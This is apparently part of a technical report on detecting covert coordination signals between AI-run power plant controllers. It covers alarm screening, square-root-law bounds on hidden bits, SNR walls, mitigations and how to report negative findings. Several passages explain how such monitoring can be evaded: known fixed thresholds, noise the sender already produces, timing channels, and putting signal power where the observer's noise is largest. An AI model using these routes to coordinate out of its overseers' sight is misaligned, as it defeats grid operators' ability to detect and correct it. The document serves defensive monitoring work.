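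An average of one case in ten years may also be misleading if many sites use the same AI model. If one copy of the model can find a physical channel at its site, other copies may find one at theirs, so there could be no cases for decades and then several in one year. A first confirmed case should raise the prior sharply for every site with the same software and much less for other sites.

### From a cheap screen to an intervention

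Because most alarms are benign, it makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and disclose nothing, and to ask for more only when those tests do not rule a case out. The assumed figures show how quickly the number of remaining cases falls.

First, a computer can screen each alarm against the operator's own records, including the register of authorised signals. If the screen keeps 90 per cent of alarms caused by messages and 4.5 per cent of benign ones, it cuts 420 benign alarms a year to about 19. Fewer than one in 200 of the remaining alarms would be a message, so they should go to an analyst rather than the control room, where staff would learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones.

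A second test must use different evidence, such as another operator's findings or a later part of the record, because a slightly different calculation on the same readings would repeat many of the same mistakes. If the second test is as good as the first and independent of it, both tests will flag fewer than one benign case a year.

The operators would need to pool their readings only at this point, about once a year, which should be easier to negotiate than a permanent exchange of raw data. The joint-timing test, with rates rounded to 60 per cent detection and 1.2 per cent false alarms, would leave about one benign case in a century. However, the three steps together would also discard half of the real messages, so operators should keep the discarded cases and reopen one if the same plant raises suspicion again.

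*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers a similar trade-off for computer networks. Acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. On a grid, waiting helps if further alarms would provide new evidence, which repeated alarms from the same sticking valve would not.

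The last step is to intervene at the plant, for example by replacing the controller. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm each mistake would do, as well as the probability of signalling. If leaving a message undisturbed would do five times as much harm as a needless interruption, intervening makes sense when the probability is above about 17 per cent, or odds of 1 to 5. The operators in the example should therefore intervene at 83 per cent but not at 9. If the intervention gives a result 20 times more probable with signalling than without it, the probability rises from 83 to 99 per cent. A result 20 times less probable with signalling would lower it from 83 to 19 per cent.

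## What an absence of alarms shows

Most searches for signalling will find nothing, and how much this lowers the odds of a signal depends on how likely the tests were to catch one. If a test with a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent would flag 99 per cent of messages of some kind, the absence of an alarm cuts the odds of such a message to about a hundredth of their prior value. If the same test would flag only 11 per cent of them, prior odds of 1 to 4,200 fall only to 1 to 4,700. A sender can keep the detection rate near the lower figure by keeping the signal weak, but a weaker signal carries less information.

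### The square-root law

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved that if an observer's chance of detecting the signal has to stay below a fixed limit, the number of bits a receiver can read reliably grows only with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples allow twice as many bits.

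The reason is that an observer can measure noise power only so precisely. The average power of n samples of pure noise with variance σ² differs from σ² by chance, typically by σ²√(2/n). The signal's power must shrink in proportion to 1/√n to stay hidden in that fluctuation. Each sample of a weak signal carries information in proportion to the signal's power, so n samples carry an amount proportional to n × 1/√n, which is √n. If the amount sent grows faster than √n, then eventually either the observer becomes almost certain to detect the signal or the receiver can no longer read it reliably. The observer needs only to measure average power, without knowing anything about the code.

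The proof assumes Gaussian noise of known variance, independent samples, and a secret that the sender and receiver share in advance. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, point out that the secret is essential if the observer gets the same readings as the receiver. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes an exception when the sender's channel to the receiver is better than its channel to the observer.

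The assumption that samples are independent matters less. In *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023), Bouette, Luzzi and Wang proved that Gaussian noise with a known correlation gives the same limit, because a reversible calculation turns it into independent noise. For some heavy-tailed noise, they found the same square-root law with a larger constant. Their follow-up, *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024), gives an upper limit on the constant for additive noise in general. Bash and colleagues showed that the law still holds when the observer knows how likely a transmission is, so the rarity of signalling doesn't change it either.

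### How many bits could pass in a day

For Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues found the constant. If the observer and receiver get the same readings, the most that can pass is about

√(nδ) / ln 2 bits

The relative entropy δ measures how much a message changes the statistics of the readings. No test's detection probability can exceed its false-alarm probability by more than √(δ/2).

Suppose an operator counts a message as unseen if that difference is at most 10 percentage points, which gives δ = 0.02. A channel sampled 30 times a second yields 2,592,000 samples a day, so about 330 bits could pass each day. The signal carrying them would have a standard deviation 1.3 per cent of the noise's. The limit of √(δ/2) is slightly loose, so a signal that produced a difference of exactly 10 points could carry about 410 bits.

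| Usable samples | Unseen bits in one day | Unseen bits in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | 330 | 6,300 |
| 1 a second | 60 | 1,150 |
| 1 a minute | 8 | 150 |

The yearly figures are only 19 times the daily ones because the observer can combine all 365 days. If a sender sent 330 bits every day, a test on the whole year with a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent would have a 93 per cent chance of detecting it. To stay undetected, the sender would have to average no more than 17 bits a day. Keeping recordings for longer therefore tightens the bound on the average daily rate.

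These figures assume stable Gaussian noise of known variance, a shared secret, a sender who can use every sample, and an analyst who runs the best possible test on the complete record. The underlying theory applies to very long messages, so the figures are less exact for the bottom row. A power station cannot set its output independently 30 times a second, so the lower rows are more realistic for most plants. The sender's symbols may also have a regular shape that makes them easier to detect. Bash and colleagues mention that the observer could then benefit from sampling faster, using the kind of symbol-rate test described earlier.

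Assuming that both sides have the same noise often overstates how much the sender can transmit covertly. According to *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026), the number of bits is proportional to the variance left after the observer subtracts everything predictable, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. Suppose a plant model leaves a variance of 1 megawatt squared in a plant's output unexplained, while a distant receiver has to read that output through random load changes with a variance of 100 megawatts squared. The bound then falls from 330 bits a day to about 3. Measuring at the suspected sender is therefore far more effective than measuring at the receiver's location.

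More sensors help in the same way. Averaging four sensors with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter, and also cuts the number of bits a sender can hide to a quarter. *Wireless Covert Communications Aided by Distributed Cooperative Jamming over Slow Fading Channels* (2021) cites a radio study in which even a slight increase in the number of the observer's antennas sharply reduced the hidden traffic.

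### When the noise level is uncertain

The square-root law no longer protects an analyst who is unsure how strong the noise should be. Suppose the true variance could be anywhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ². In the worst case, a test of average power cannot detect a signal weaker than

(ρ − 1/ρ) × σ²

however long the record is. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies this limit to brain recordings, calls it the SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise is known to within 5 per cent, ρ is 1.05 and the wall is at 9.8 per cent of the noise power. A signal just below it could carry about 174,000 bits a day at 30 samples a second.

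*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this calculation overstates how much the sender can hide, because the noise is rarely at the level that is worst for the observer. The paper instead averages over all possible noise levels. With the same 5 per cent uncertainty and a difference of 10 percentage points, its formula allows a signal with 0.9 per cent of the noise power, or about 17,000 bits a day. That is still 50 times the square-root figure, and the total grows in proportion to time as long as the analyst cannot determine the noise level.

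*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that an observer can use quiet periods to measure the noise accurately, even without knowing when a transmission might occur. This works if the noise level is steady, but on a grid it changes slowly, so even a good baseline leaves some uncertainty. Wang and colleagues suggest that such slow changes are one reason practical hidden radio links can keep up a constant rate.

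Pooling data from several sensors does not remove the SNR wall. In a simulation in *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017), two radio sensors with different uncertainties needed a combined signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0.6954, the sum of their separate walls. A strong signal at one sensor can make up for a weak signal at the other, but if both sensors are below their own walls, the pair is below the combined wall. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that a test that compares sensors also has a wall, caused by uncertainty about how the noise is correlated.

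The square-root bound also fails in three cases that matter to a grid operator:

- The observer relies on a fixed threshold that the sender knows. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) gives an example in which a constant hidden rate is then possible at any power limit. The shared monitor for the eastern grid had published reporting limits of 2 and 10 megawatts, so its silence restricts the size of a signal but does not support a figure of 330 bits.
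- The sender already produces some of the noise. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) distinguishes replacing noise from adding to it. If a controller's normal output includes random choices, a message with the same statistics would leave nothing for a statistical test to find.
- The information is in the timing of events. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* cites work showing that some timing channels allow a constant hidden rate if the secret is long enough.

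If an operator has measured the noise to within 5 per cent and its plants can use about one sample a second, it should therefore quote a range of 60 to 580 bits a day. The lower figure is valid only if the noise level is known almost exactly.

### How little a coordination signal needs

These bounds are reassuring about data theft. Under the square-root law, sending a one-megabyte file undetected at 30 samples a second would take more than a million years. With 5 per cent uncertainty about the noise, it would take about 15 months, which is still impractical for most thieves.

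Coordination needs much less data. Two controllers that already share a plan may need only one bit to signal when to start. Choosing among 16 prepared plans takes four bits, and naming an hour in the coming week takes fewer than eight. An alleged signal in Alberta's electricity market, indicating that Capital Power would keep some capacity expensive all day, was about this short.

An absence of alarms can put an upper limit on how much information two plants exchange, but it can't show that they are not coordinating. At 30 samples a second, a sender could pass one bit a day with a one-in-1,000 chance that the receiver misreads it, and the best test's probability of detecting the signal would be at most 0.2 percentage points above its false-alarm probability. The signal would be about 0.2 per cent of the noise, which may be finer than a real actuator can manage. Even so, it is unrealistic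 to expect a statistical test to exclude every one-bit message.

### Channels with a proof of covertness

Researchers have published channels inside control systems that they describe as provably covert. *The Chatty-Sensor* presents one from a corrupt sensor to a corrupt actuator, with an honest controller between them, and claims that nobody can practically distinguish the two devices from benign ones. Herzberg and Kfir designed their leaky actuator for settings like nuclear plants, where rules require complete isolation between the safety systems and the data-acquisition network. Some plants enforce this with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, but a channel through the physical process bypasses them.

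The chatty sensor is claimed to be undetectable from its output, because its noise has a distribution indistinguishable from a benign sensor's. If the claim holds, collecting more of the same readings will not reveal the device. The claim does not cover someone who inspects the device's software, learns its secret or replaces it with a trusted sensor. A proof of this kind also depends on the model of a benign device. If real sensors of that type have noise that drifts with temperature, for example, a corrupt one that follows the idealised model could stand out.

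### Reducing the channel without catching anyone

An operator can also add restrictions that make signalling harder, without knowing whether anyone is signalling. Each restriction must be in equipment that the suspect controller cannot change. The costs below are calculated from simple models, not measured on working plants.

Making a controller's set-points coarser or less frequent limits how much information its commands can carry. A controller that can set a plant's output anywhere from 0 to 100 megawatts in steps of 0.1 megawatts, every four seconds, could send up to 215,000 bits a day. Steps of 5 megawatts reduce the maximum to 95,000. Keeping the original steps but allowing only one change every five minutes reduces it to 2,900, and applying both restrictions reduces it to 1,300. Slowing the commands is more effective because the number of bits is proportional to the number of commands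 but grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. These limits hold whatever the noise is, provided that changes happen at fixed times, because variable timing could carry information too.

The plant then follows demand less closely. Rounding to the nearest 5 megawatts causes errors of up to 2.5 megawatts. If demand rises by 2 megawatts a minute, the set-point is 10 megawatts behind by the end of each interval, and other plants have to cover the difference. Coarse steps can also make a controller alternate between two levels, which an analyst could mistake for an on-off code.

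Random dither is variation added on purpose to bury a signal. It reduces the hidden information only if the analyst can subtract it and the receiver cannot. If neither can, both have more noise and the ratio in Ahmadi and colleagues' formula moves towards one. This can help the sender if the analyst had the better measurements. The sender must not know the dither's values either. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) shows that a sender who knows the random noise on a channel can keep sending hidden information at a constant rate. People who want to hide a message may also create interference themselves, to make the observer less sure of the noise level (He and colleagues).

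Dither also makes control less accurate. In the simple plant model used to explain dynamic watermarking, dither with a quarter of the variance of the plant's own disturbance makes the controlled quantity's variance 25 per cent larger. If that disturbance is the receiver's only noise, the dither reduces the hidden information by 20 per cent. A 90 per cent reduction would make the controlled quantity's variance ten times what it is without dither, so the quantity would stray about three times as far from its target.

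A filter that removes variation above 0.5 Hz leaves about one usable sample a second, which lowers the square-root bound from 330 bits a day to 60. But filters also delay the signals a controller needs. With a simple first-order filter at 0.5 Hz, a controller meant to damp a natural mode at 0.4 Hz would act 39 degrees late and with less force, providing only 61 per cent of its intended damping. A sharper cut-off would block more of the hidden signal but would usually add more delay.

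A battery next to a plant can absorb changes in its output before they reach the grid. Absorbing a 3-megawatt step takes 50 kilowatt-hours if the step lasts a minute and 3 megawatt-hours if it lasts an hour, so blocking slow codes requires a much larger battery. Operators can also divide a grid into two parts joined only by a direct-current link that carries constant power. This blocks frequency signals between the parts, but neither part can then help the other when a power station fails. If operators program the link to respond to frequency so that the parts can help each other, signals can pass between them again. Dividing the grid also makes signals within each part easier to read, because the same change in load moves a smaller grid's frequency more.

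### Reporting a negative finding

"No signalling detected" is a useful result only if readers know what the search could have detected. A report should give at least the frequency band searched, the smallest signal the search would have found, how long such a signal had to last to be detected, and the places and dates covered.

The smallest signal that a search can reliably detect is larger than its detection threshold. *Eighteen new fast radio bursts in the High Time Resolution Universe survey* (2024), an astronomy paper, explains that a threshold of ten times the noise misses half of the bursts whose true strength is exactly ten times the noise, and 16 per cent of those at eleven times. The report should therefore give the signal size that the search finds 90 per cent of the time, which in this example is about 11.3 times the noise. Real noise is seldom perfectly Gaussian, so the analyst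 should measure this size by adding artificial signals to copies of the actual recordings and counting how many the search recovers. The report should also state where the size applies, since a 2-megawatt swing on a line may come from a larger one at the plant.

A useful statement could read: "We searched the output of 150 of the region's 200 controlled plants from January to December for steady oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz. We would have found 90 per cent of oscillations that measured at least 0.5 megawatts at the plant and lasted at least ten minutes. We found none without a confirmed benign cause. Recordings were missing for 6 per cent of the time. We did not search for irregular codes, slower signals or patterns in event timing."

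Such a statement lets readers estimate an upper limit on how often transmissions of this kind occur. If they occur at random, finding none in a year of complete data means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average rate at the plants covered was below about 3.3 a year. With 6 per cent of the data missing, the limit rises to about 3.5. A search that compares plants in pairs has lower coverage, because 150 of 200 plants form only 56 per cent of the possible pairs.

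If the report gives a bound in bits, it should state next to it the assumed noise uncertainty and the highest chance of detection that still counts as unseen. It should also list any alarms the control room had suppressed and any hours left out because they were too noisy. Those hours matter because, by Ahmadi and colleagues' calculation, a sender who wants to stay hidden does best to put most of the signal's power where the observer's noise is greatest.
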